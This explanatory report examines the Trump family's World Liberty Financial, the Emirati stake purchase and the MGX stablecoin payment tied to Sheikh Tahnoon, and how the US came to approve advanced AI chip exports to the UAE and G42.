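# World Liberty Financial, Emirati money and the UAE's access to American AI chips

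## The companies, the people and the limits on chip exports

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Donald Trump, his sons, the family of his friend Steve Witkoff and two other partners launched in September 2024. In January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), agreed to buy 49% of the company. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, would use its dollar-pegged token to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. Two weeks later, the Trump administration agreed to let the UAE import far more advanced American AI chips than the Biden administration had allowed. In November, the Commerce Department cleared chip exports to G42, an AI company that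 Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, describes a possible "pay to play" scheme. World Liberty and the White House deny any connection between the business deals and the chip decisions. A Pulitzer-winning 2025 New York Times investigation found no evidence that anyone explicitly offered the chips in return for the Binance payment, but it was written before the 49% purchase became public.

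### World Liberty and its founders

Trump introduced the company on 16 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election, in a livestream on the social network X. Hussein and Gomez Licon (2024), in *Donald Trump introduced new cryptocurrency venture without offering any details*, reported that he told viewers little about what it would do. The company later marketed itself as a kind of internet bank where customers would borrow and lend digital currencies. According to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*, World Liberty at first sold only a token, added a stablecoin in March 2025 and opened its lending product only in January 2026.

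Zachary Folkman and Chase Herro brought the crypto experience, but their record was mixed. Hackers had stolen $2 million from their previous platform, Dough Finance, that July. Steve Witkoff, a New York property developer who had known Trump for about 40 years, met the two men through his son Zach and introduced them to the Trumps. The Dispatch lists Zach and his brother Alex as co-founders, along with Trump's sons Eric, Donald Jr. and Barron. Trump took the title "Chief Crypto Advocate". After the election he made Steve Witkoff his special envoy to the Middle East. Zach Witkoff went on running World Liberty day to day with Folkman and Herro, and was doing business in the Gulf while his father represented the United States there.

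The company's first product, WLFI, is a token that lets holders vote on some company decisions. It is not a share, and holders receive no dividends and no part of the revenue (Daodu, 2026, *How Trump's Family Made Money From World Liberty as Its Token Fell*). World Liberty began selling WLFI in October 2024 with a goal of $300 million, and by the end of the month it had sold $2.7 million, less than 1% of that.

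Buyers arrived after Trump won the election, and by the spring of 2025 sales had passed $550 million. Justin Sun, a Chinese-born crypto billionaire whom the Securities and Exchange Commission was suing for fraud, spent $75 million; he denies that his purchases were related to his case. The forensics firm Nansen analysed the sales for The New York Times and found many investors abroad, some of them in the UAE. American law bars foreigners from donating to presidential campaigns or inaugural funds, but they could buy WLFI. An executive of a Hong Kong firm told the newspaper that supporting Trump's inauguration was the main reason to buy. David Wachsman, a spokesman for World Liberty, replied that no investor or partner had ever asked for political favouritism. The surge does not prove him wrong, since investors could expect a crypto-friendly president to be good for the whole industry, but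 the product itself had not changed between October, when hardly anybody wanted it, and December.

Much of this money went to the president's family. World Liberty's "Gold Paper", a document similar to a prospectus, directs most of the net revenue from token sales to a Trump family entity called DT Marks DEFI LLC. The family and its affiliates also received 22.5 billion WLFI at the launch. In April 2025 the company's website still gave the Trump entity's ownership as 60%. The Emirati vehicle had agreed in January to buy 49%, and the two stakes add up to more than 100%, so the website's figure was wrong or outdated.

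President Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage, and White House spokeswomen have repeatedly given this as the reason he has no conflict of interest. However, he still benefits from the money. Estimates of how much he received differ, even though they draw on the same financial disclosure for 2025. Associated Press' *Trump filing shows he took in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses* (2026) reports more than $500 million from World Liberty, while Reuters' *Trump made more than $1.4 billion in crypto last year* (2026) reports almost $800 million going to his companies. Reviewers categorize the filing's entries differently, as Daodu notes, and Trump shares the income of these entities with relatives.

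Later buyers of WLFI have done badly. World Liberty sold the token privately for between 1.5 and 5 cents, according to Fortune (2025). Public trading began on 1 September 2025, when the price reached about 33 cents, and by 4 December 2026 it was just under one cent. *Trump family's flagship crypto firm rocked by token meltdown* (Egan, 2026) reported that the company had sold crypto at a loss to avoid liquidation. These losses do not reduce the cash the family had already taken from World Liberty, which Reuters estimated at more than $1.6 billion up to the end of November 2026, as cited by Daodu.

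### How a stablecoin earns money

Neither of the two Emirati transactions was a purchase of WLFI. One was for shares in the company, and the other used its stablecoin.

A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer sells each token for a dollar, holds the money in a reserve of safe assets, such as cash and US Treasury bills, and gives the dollar back when somebody returns the token. Until then, the issuer and its partners keep the interest the reserve earns. The business depends mainly on this income and works much like a bank that pays no interest on deposits.

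A stablecoin issuer's yearly reserve income is roughly the value of the tokens in circulation multiplied by the yield on the reserve. With $1 billion of tokens in circulation and a yield of 4%, the reserve brings in $40 million a year before costs. If a customer buys $1 billion of tokens and redeems them a day later, the issuer earns only about $110,000. Somebody who pays $2 billion for stablecoins receives tokens worth the same amount, so the issuer gains only the interest earned while the tokens stay in circulation, plus any benefit to its reputation from having a large customer.

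Zach Witkoff announced World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, on 25 March 2025, and pitched it to "sovereign investors and major institutions". BitGo, a crypto custody company, issues USD1 and keeps the reserves in cash, government money market funds and similar assets. World Liberty receives fees from those reserves, and the Trump family takes its part of the profit through its shares. The income shrinks when holders cash out, as many did in late 2026. *Trump's crypto side hustles go bust* (Dye, 2026), a hostile commentary, puts the supply at about $2.4 billion at the start of December, down by more than a third in a month and less than half of its February peak.

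### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, and has been the country's national security adviser for years. By 2023 he had also become the main organiser of the ruling family's sovereign wealth, and The New York Times puts the amount he controls at $1.5 trillion. He chairs G42, which works in AI, cloud computing, genomics and other fields, and which the newspaper describes as under his personal control. He also chairs MGX, which G42 helped to set up, and, according to the Washington Institute, the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council.

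In most countries different people would hold these jobs, and some would have to stay independent of the others. An American official who discussed chips with Sheikh Tahnoon as the UAE's national security adviser was also talking to the chairman of the company that wanted to buy them. An outsider also cannot tell from his titles alone whether an investment by a firm he chairs is a private bet, a placement of state funds or a favour from one government to the head of another.

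### G42's Chinese ties and the licence requirement

G42 needed the most powerful AI chips, which American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design. Its dealings with Chinese companies were an obstacle to getting them. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up American citizenship for Emirati citizenship and had earlier led a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that critics have accused of serious privacy breaches. According to the Washington Institute, he made a deal between that subsidiary and Huawei, the Chinese technology company, just before G42 was founded.

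In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to consider G42 for the Entity List, the register of foreign firms that Americans may not freely supply. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) described G42's relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI, both of which the US government had blacklisted. It also described a network of companies around Xiao that, Gallagher wrote, materially supported the Chinese military. G42 categorically denied the allegations. The Malaysian Insight's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) quotes the company as saying its policy was to align fully with its American partners and not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technology.

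American officials worried that chips sent to the Gulf could be smuggled to China, or that Chinese users could use them remotely while they stayed in Abu Dhabi. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the concern that Chinese institutions were renting computing power from overseas cloud services, or building data centres through shell companies in countries that could still import chips. Controls on shipments to China do not prevent renting, because the renter never takes possession of a chip. The UAE had also held joint exercises with the Chinese military, and some in the Biden administration feared that Emirati data centres would help China develop weapons with AI.

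The administration responded in October 2023 by extending its export licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The new rule covered countries with a heightened risk of chips being diverted to China, and Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* gives the UAE as its example. Sellers now needed the Commerce Department's permission to ship such chips to Emirati buyers, and the department could attach conditions or refuse.

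Washington used this as leverage. Alan Estevez, then an under secretary of commerce, later told The New York Times that he had warned the sheikh that he had to choose between American and Chinese technology partners. After months of negotiation, G42 agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft, and the administration granted some licences in return. The licences covered small quantities of chips and limited what G42 could do with them.

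Whether G42 kept its side is disputed, and both Republicans and Democrats have raised doubts. In a 2024 letter released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, two Republican chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked for an intelligence briefing on the Microsoft partnership. They wrote that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to entities with links to China, including some that were working to evade American sanctions and export controls. Senate Banking Democrats point to a July 2024 Bloomberg report that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund, and they argue that G42 was moving its Chinese holdings out of sight. The transfer could also have been a real divestment, depending on who controlled the fund afterwards.

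The most serious allegation in the same report is that American intelligence caught G42 providing technology that improved Chinese missiles. The Democrats cite the Financial Times, which attributed the claim to Biden-era intelligence officials, so it is press reporting of an intelligence judgement, not a public finding. If the allegation is true, G42 had already helped the Chinese military when it promised to break with China.

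### The cap in the AI Diffusion rule

Bargaining company by company was slow, and in its last days the Biden administration tried to replace much of it with a general system. On 13 January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept almost unrestricted access to American chips, and adversaries such as China remained shut out. Nearly every other country, including the UAE, was in the middle tier and faced a cap on chip imports.

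The Commerce Department capped total processing performance rather than the number of chips. Each middle-tier country could import 790 million units of performance in total between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). An H100 thus counts for about 15,800 units, and a newer chip with twice the performance would have used up twice as much of the allowance.

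Countries and companies could exceed this cap, however. A country could double its allowance by reaching an agreement with Washington. A company like G42 could apply for "validated end user" status by making verifiable commitments on security and human rights. It would then have had a much higher limit of its own, and its imports would no longer have counted towards the national cap. American cloud companies could get a similar status and place up to 7% of their total computing power in any one middle-tier country. Comparing the cap of 50,000 chips over three years with the 500,000 a year in the May 2025 agreement therefore overstates the change in policy, although the change was still large. The bigger difference may be in the conditions, because the Biden rule required G42 to satisfy the Commerce Department on security before exceeding the cap.

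Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Winter-Levy observes that this was partly self-interest, but the companies also made a strategic argument that countries unable to get American chips would buy Chinese ones. Biden officials answered that China could not yet export advanced chips in quantity, so the United States could set terms. The rule also had Republican supporters, among them Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. This debate bears on the later allegations because a new administration had reasons unrelated to World Liberty to drop the caps, and it would have heard them from some of the largest American technology companies even if no Emirati had bought a share.

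The cap never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before that date, it records, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it. The 2023 licence requirement remained, so the Commerce Department could still decide how many chips G42 could buy.

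## The two Emirati deals with World Liberty

### The sale of 49% to Aryam

On 16 January 2025, Eric Trump signed a contract to sell 49% of World Liberty for $500 million to Aryam Investment 1, a vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon and a few co-investors. The two people who signed for the Emirati side also held top positions at G42, according to Weiss.

The sale stayed secret for a year. The Wall Street Journal revealed it on 31 January 2026, citing company documents and people familiar with the matter, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed the sale to Fortune, but some details, including the split of the first payment, rest on the Journal's reporting. Eric Trump had not disclosed the sale when Fortune asked him in May 2025 whether G42 had invested, replying that he would not "get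 to who the investors are".

How the deal came about is less clear. Senate Banking Democrats, drawing largely on the Journal, write that Steve Witkoff went to the UAE for a crypto conference soon after Trump named him as envoy, and met Sheikh Tahnoon on the trip. About a week later, two companies called Aryam Investment 1 were formed, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. This timing suggests that the trip led to the sale, but according to The Edge Singapore, a person familiar with the sheikh's investment told the Journal that the investors had reviewed the deal for some months. World Liberty was exactly four months old when the deal was signed, so if this is right, the review probably began before Witkoff's trip.

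World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had any role in the deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*. Two days after the Journal's story, Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). He added that his sons and his family were handling the business.

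### Where the $500 million went

Aryam was to pay in two equal instalments. Of the first $250 million, about $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs. Together, these entities received at least 87% of the instalment, leaving no more than $32 million for the other partners and the company.

Wachsman defended the sale as an ordinary case of a private company "raising capital". The reported split doesn't fit that description very well, because a company that raises capital usually issues new shares and spends the money on its business. The $187 million is almost exactly 75% of $250 million, and the Trump family held a 75% share of World Liberty before the sale. The existing owners appear to have sold part of their own holdings and divided the price in proportion to their stakes.

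The second $250 million was due by 15 July 2025, and the Journal could not determine who received it. According to Fortune (2026), Trump's financial disclosure for 2025, released in June 2026, shows that two of his entities, DT Marks DEFI and DT Marks SC, made nearly $263 million from the sale after costs. House Oversight Democrats (2026) note that Trump personally owns 70% of one of the family entities that received money. If the family's side took 75% of the full $500 million, it received $375 million, and 70% of that is $262.5 million. If Aryam had paid only the first half, the same calculation would give about $131 million. So Aryam very probably paid in full, and the Trump family's side very probably received around $375 million, about twice the amount in the Journal's report. This inference relies on the match between the figures and assumes that Trump owns 70% of both entities.

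### What Aryam bought

A price of $500 million for 49% values the whole company at about $1.02 billion. In January 2025 World Liberty was still selling only the WLFI token, and Aryam's purchase gave it no rights to that token, according to Ledger Insights' *Trump linked crypto venture World Liberty sold 49% stake*. The purchase therefore excluded the company's only known source of income, and DT Marks DEFI kept its claim to 75% of the proceeds from WLFI sales.

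Two days after the Journal's story, Forbes published an article headlined "Why The Trump-UAE Crypto Deal Made No Financial Sense—For The Emiratis". Senate Banking Democrats cite it in their report and call the terms "uniquely favorable to the Trump family". The missing token revenue is a good reason to agree with them, because a buyer who wanted a normal return would have asked what else the company could earn.

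The stablecoin may be part of the answer. In his financial disclosure, Trump reported $65.6 million from the sale of equity in WLF Holdco, World Liberty's parent, according to The Block's *President Trump's financial disclosures show hundreds of millions in crypto-related income*. He also reported nearly $197 million from equity in a company called Stablecoin Holdco, according to The Edge Singapore. Together, the two amounts make up the $263 million, so about three quarters of the money was for the stablecoin business. World Liberty did not announce USD1 until nearly ten weeks after the contract.

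That business did become valuable for a while. A Bloomberg analysis, published in the Daily Herald as *Trump family's stablecoin wealth fueled by Binance relationship*, valued it at roughly $1.7 billion in 2026. At that valuation, a 49% share would have been worth about $830 million, well above what Aryam paid for its whole stake. But nobody could have counted on this in January 2025, and the stablecoin's first big customer was MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Forbes's headline is therefore more convincing as a judgment of the price at signing than of how the investment turned out.

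Aryam also got some influence over World Liberty. House Oversight Democrats write that the deal gave two of the five seats on World Liberty's board to G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman. Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff held two of the others. Two directors cannot outvote the other three, but they can normally see a company's accounts and plans. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, worked for World Liberty as an adviser. According to the same Democrats, Xiao and Edelman were also on the board of MGX.

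### The Trump family's remaining share

The published figures for the family's share of World Liberty fall from 75% to about 38%, and they are not all consistent. Benzinga, citing Forbes, gives 75% for the end of December 2024. World Liberty's website still gave 60% in April 2025, three months after the contract with Aryam, but had changed the figure to 40% by June. Trump's disclosure for 2025 lists the stake as 38.25%, according to a July 2026 letter to him on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website.

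The first and last of these figures are consistent. If every owner sold 49% of its stake, the family kept 51% of its 75%, or 38.25%. The 40% could be that number rounded up.

The 60% is harder to explain, unless the website was out of date. Aryam may have received its shares in stages as it paid for them, but a transfer of half of them would have left the family with about 57%, and the website's figure dropped to 40% before the second payment was due. Forbes reported in June 2025 that the family had quietly reduced its stake, so more than seven months before the Journal named the buyer, the public could have known that somebody had acquired a large part of World Liberty.

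Trump has an indirect interest of about 27% in World Liberty, less than his family's total stake, because his relatives own 30% of DT Marks DEFI.

### MGX's payment to Binance

In the second deal, which was public almost from the beginning, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin. People often describe this deal wrongly. The UnPopulist's *Trump's Spectacularly Corrupt Crypto-for-Chips Deal With the UAE*, for example, describes an Arab sheikh helping to "pump billions into the Trump family fortune", but MGX did not invest the $2 billion in World Liberty.

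MGX made the investment in March 2025, the same month in which World Liberty announced USD1. The choice of currency became public on 1 May, at a crypto conference in Dubai. Schwartz and Weiss (2025), in *How the Trump family is poised to profit*, credit Eric Trump with the announcement, while The New York Times credits Zach Witkoff. World Liberty declined to give Schwartz and Weiss any further details, but a payment of this kind normally works as follows:

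1. The buyer, here MGX, pays $2 billion to BitGo, the company that issues USD1. BitGo creates two billion tokens and hands them over.
2. MGX sends the tokens to Binance and receives its stake in the exchange.
3. BitGo keeps the $2 billion in reserve, and World Liberty receives the reserve income, less BitGo's fee.
4. If Binance returns the tokens, BitGo pays it $2 billion from the reserve, and the income stops.

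The income lasts until Binance, or anyone it passes the tokens to, redeems them. At a 4% yield, $2 billion brings in $80 million a year, and the Trump family's 38% of that is about $30 million. Senate Banking Democrats cite the same two amounts from Bloomberg.

Schwartz and Weiss also arrived at $80 million, but as the most the Trump family could earn in a year. This was too high because $80 million is the whole business's income. Writing in May 2025, they could not have known that another investor had bought 49% of World Liberty. If the company distributed its profits in proportion to ownership, Aryam would receive about $39 million of the $80 million, more than the Trumps.

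Sheikh Tahnoon had a commercial reason to prefer USD1, whether or not he wanted to please the White House. MGX, which he chairs, picked a stablecoin whose profits would go partly to another investment vehicle that he backed. This complicates the usual account of the deal as a gift to the president's family. But MGX itself earned nothing from the choice, and any of the larger stablecoins would have settled the payment just as well.

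### What the payment has earned

Schwartz and Weiss gave several reasons the real income might be lower than $80 million. Binance could cash in the tokens at once, and some of the reserve might be in cash that earned nothing. Binance might also have negotiated a share of the interest, as it had in a similar arrangement with Circle, the issuer of the second-largest stablecoin. Circle paid Binance $60 million up front, plus a monthly fee, for promoting its token and keeping part of the exchange's treasury in it.

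In July 2025 Binance's wallets still held more than $2 billion of USD1. Roberts (2026), in *Trump's crypto empire is crumbling*, writes that the exchange had not moved to cash out by the end of November 2026, and that it held $2 billion of the roughly $2.5 billion in circulation. On whether Binance gets a share of the interest, Bloomberg's analysis cites a person familiar with the matter and a World Liberty spokesperson as saying that the company shares no revenue with Binance. BitGo takes about 0.3% of the reserves a year.

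Bloomberg assumed a yield of 3.5%. After BitGo's fee, that leaves 3.2%, or $64 million a year on $2 billion, of which the Trump family's share is about $24 million. Over the 19 months from May 2025 to the end of November 2026, World Liberty would have earned between $100 million (at 3.2%) and $127 million (at the full 4%) from MGX's payment. The family's share would be $39 million to $48 million, before the company's other costs. These estimates assume that the $2 billion stayed in place. Binance's customers also keep USD1 on the exchange, so the balance there does not prove that Binance kept the tokens it got from MGX.

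Even the higher estimate is only about an eighth of what the family's side probably received for the shares. But the Binance payment got most of the attention in 2025 because the share sale was still secret. Two weeks after the Dubai announcement, the Democratic senators Warren and Merkley (2025) asked Zach Witkoff to preserve World Liberty's communications with the White House and federal agencies. They cited the MGX payment as their reason for requesting the company's messages about the stablecoin.

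The payment also made USD1 look like a major stablecoin. The value of the tokens in circulation rose from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. These figures are for the coin, and the issuer owes that money to the holders, although Senate Banking Democrats present the increase as a rise in the market value of World Liberty. Size matters for a new stablecoin because large customers want to know they can move big sums in and out. By the time of Bloomberg's analysis, the reserves had reached $4.7 billion, and Bloomberg expected World Liberty to keep about $147 million of income from them in 2026.

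Binance's role is the strangest part of the arrangement, because it could redeem its $2 billion of USD1, buy Treasury bills and keep the interest. Omid Malekan, a Columbia Business School professor whom Schwartz and Weiss interviewed, suggested that World Liberty might have offered Binance the best terms. Later reports that Binance gets no share of the revenue make this less likely, although World Liberty does give it a promotions budget. Tether, the largest issuer, doesn't share revenue with exchanges either, but it has nearly $190 billion of tokens in circulation and needs any one exchange much less. Binance could be holding some of the USD1 because an exchange needs stablecoins for its daily business. Binance, whose founder Trump pardoned in October 2025, denies giving World Liberty preferential treatment.

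### The trust bank

In 2026 World Liberty applied to set up its own bank. The World Liberty Trust Company would issue and redeem stablecoins, hold customers' assets and convert between dollars and tokens. It could then do much of the work World Liberty pays BitGo to do. A fee of 0.3% on reserves of $4.7 billion comes to about $14 million a year.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, gave the plan preliminary approval in August 2026, but the bank must meet the regulator's conditions before it can open. Later that month the Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon was also backing this venture. He and his co-investors own 49% of the bank's parent, WLTC Holdings, through an entity called StringZ Holding, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). The White House again denied any conflict of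 interest.

The application form that the OCC published does not name this parent, and the applicants wrote "n/a" in the space for a holding company. That doesn't necessarily mean they hid the owners from the regulator, since American law exempts the parents of many trust-only banks from the rules for bank holding companies, and applicants can give ownership details in a confidential part of the file. But the public could not have learned from the form that a foreign government's national security adviser was a major investor in a bank that the president's family was asking a federal agency to approve.

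### The fall in November 2026

WLFI lost about half of its remaining value on the last weekend of November 2026, hours after World Liberty began selling other crypto holdings to save a loan backed by the token (White, 2026, *Trump’s crypto company scrambles to save a loan*). USD1 briefly fell to 94 cents, until the trading firm Jump Crypto bought the cheap tokens and redeemed them.

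## How the UAE's chip approvals were negotiated and granted

Most of what the public knows about the chip talks comes from the New York Times investigation of September 2025, which is available in full on the Pulitzer Prizes website. The reporters interviewed more than 75 people, many of whom spoke anonymously, and read private correspondence. The White House disputes parts of their account. The later steps are easier to establish because governments and companies announced most of them.

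### From the March visit to the May framework

Sheikh Tahnoon came to Washington in March 2025 to ask for an export policy that would let the UAE buy more of the most advanced chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella visited him at an Emirati compound near the city, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined by video. Trump hosted him for dinner at the White House with much of the cabinet. Steve Witkoff sat next to the sheikh, and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, sat at the end of the table. The public did not yet know about the sheikh's stake in World Liberty or Edelman's seat on its board.

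Trump's officials disagreed about the request. David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year, mainly to keep them from China. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after meeting for about half an hour with the right-wing activist Laura Loomer. She told the Times that she objected to Feith partly because of his father's politics, and not because of the chip talks.

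David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, then became a key figure in the talks. He argued that with proper safeguards, chip sales to the Middle East should be practically unlimited. On a podcast in May, he said the choice was whether Gulf countries would be "the piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I." Nvidia had made the same argument against the Biden caps. Other American negotiators complained that Sacks's open support had weakened their leverage.

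In early May a new proposal raised the number of chips from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. A fifth would go to G42, about as many as the whole country would have received under the earlier version. Bloomberg's report on the draft, carried by Fortune (2025), also gave a figure of 500,000 a year through 2027, and put G42's purchases over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s.

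Several senior officials tried to block the proposal or toughen it. They wanted the UAE to promise at the outset that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks answered that further demands could sink the deal and that the two sides could work out security guarantees later. According to two people familiar with the matter, Witkoff told senior White House officials that they had to finish before Trump's trip to the Middle East.

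On 13 May, two days before the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion rule. The older licence requirement for the UAE stayed in force, as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) confirms. A separate requirement for companies headquartered in China also stayed in force and, according to Mondaq, applies to their subsidiaries in places such as the UAE.

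Trump and Sheikh Mohamed then unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it. The plan, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers. The UAE promised to prevent diversion of the technology, and both governments promised stricter checks on who was using it. But the agreement still needed final approval, and the security guarantees that the objecting officials wanted were still to come.

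### The wait for licences

The first licences went to American companies. Microsoft received approval in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips to the UAE, including advanced GB300s, according to Fortune (2025). In October the administration cleared Nvidia sales worth tens of billions of dollars, but only for data centres that American companies run. G42 was still waiting for approval, and a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had "gold-standard" protection against diversion to China and could safely own the chips itself (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*).

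Money was one reason for the delay. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reported that, the week before the October approval, Huang had expressed frustration that the chips could not ship until the UAE settled its investments in the United States. The UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that each side would match the other's contributions dollar for dollar. The administration thus openly made the chips conditional on Emirati investment in the American economy. Attracting such investment is a common aim of trade policy, and a payment to the president's family company would be a different matter.

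The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department authorised the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 was to get under the May framework. The department said the approval would promote American dominance in AI and that G42 had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department was still discussing with the company.

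G42 said in a press release distributed by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that its existing compliance system for such chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern their use. American officials also wanted to see for themselves who was using the data centres. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would give American policymakers "total transparency". In April, however, the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" the system, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

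### The same number for Saudi Arabia

The November statement also authorised Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) notes that the statement came hours after Trump had hosted the Saudi crown prince at an investment forum in Washington. The timing therefore probably had more to do with the Saudi visit than with anything in Abu Dhabi. Senate Banking Democrats list the G42 licence among ten policy actions that benefited the UAE, but their entry doesn't mention Humain.

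Humain got the same number of chips as G42 without any known stake in World Liberty, which weakens the case that G42 owed its November licence to the company. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats both approvals as part of a broader policy of using chips in diplomacy, which fits the equal numbers better. Favouritism is still possible, because a neutral official might have given G42 fewer chips or made it wait longer if its history with Huawei made it a riskier customer than Humain.

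Humain also seems to have received its chips before the UAE did. Arabian Business reported Humain's first Nvidia shipment shortly before the end of 2025. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery to the UAE on 8 May 2026.

### Access without licences

The United States began treating the two countries differently in July 2026. Since 10 July, Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence. The same exemption covers eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The Commerce Department also said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the firm that paid Binance in USD1.

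The department made the change by moving the UAE into a group of countries made up mainly of NATO members and other close allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, and Saudi Arabia isn't in the group. So from this point on, the UAE clearly got better terms than Saudi Arabia.

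The department cited decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* reported the decision as a reward for that help. The war plausibly explains the timing, since the World Liberty deals were more than a year old by then. It less obviously explains why G42 was exempted, because the department did not extend the government's exemption to state-owned companies in general. G42's role as builder of the campus may explain its exemption.

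The exemption lets G42 and Core42 receive chips, but not the military and other sensitive goods that the same rule opened to Emirati government agencies. Controls on forbidden users and uses still apply. The two companies' exemption expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep their status after that they must either become American companies or apply again. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would presumably end Sheikh Tahnoon's control of the company, which makes the deadline an unusually hard condition for a supposed favour to him.

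Until the deadline, the rule removes an opportunity for officials to object. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer be able to debate internally over companies like G42, whose licences had been contentious partly because the companies might serve Chinese customers. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the change in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

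### What has been delivered

The figure of 500,000 chips a year is still a ceiling, and far fewer may have arrived. Al Otaiba announced the first delivery in May 2026 and said more chips were on the way. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) does not give the number of chips or identify the buyer. The July exemption makes later deliveries harder to track, because exporters no longer need a licence that specifies a quantity.

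The campus is also far from complete. G42 has begun building Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI whose first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. In March, after the war began, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed people who expect the first phase to continue with extra protection and the other 4 gigawatts to be spread around the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

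Congress could still tighten the rules. Hancock reported that after Huang's downfall at Nvidia in November 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed for new chip controls in the annual defence bill. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told her he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts, probably with closer attention to compliance.

### Witkoff, Sacks and Larkin

The Times found that the chip talks and the World Liberty deals overlapped in time and involved some of the same people. The most prominent was Steve Witkoff, who had connections in the UAE from his property career. Emirati investors had put money into a New York hotel that his company bought, a deal Edelman had worked on. Four administration officials told the newspaper that some in the White House saw Witkoff as a valuable supporter of the UAE because Trump listened to him.

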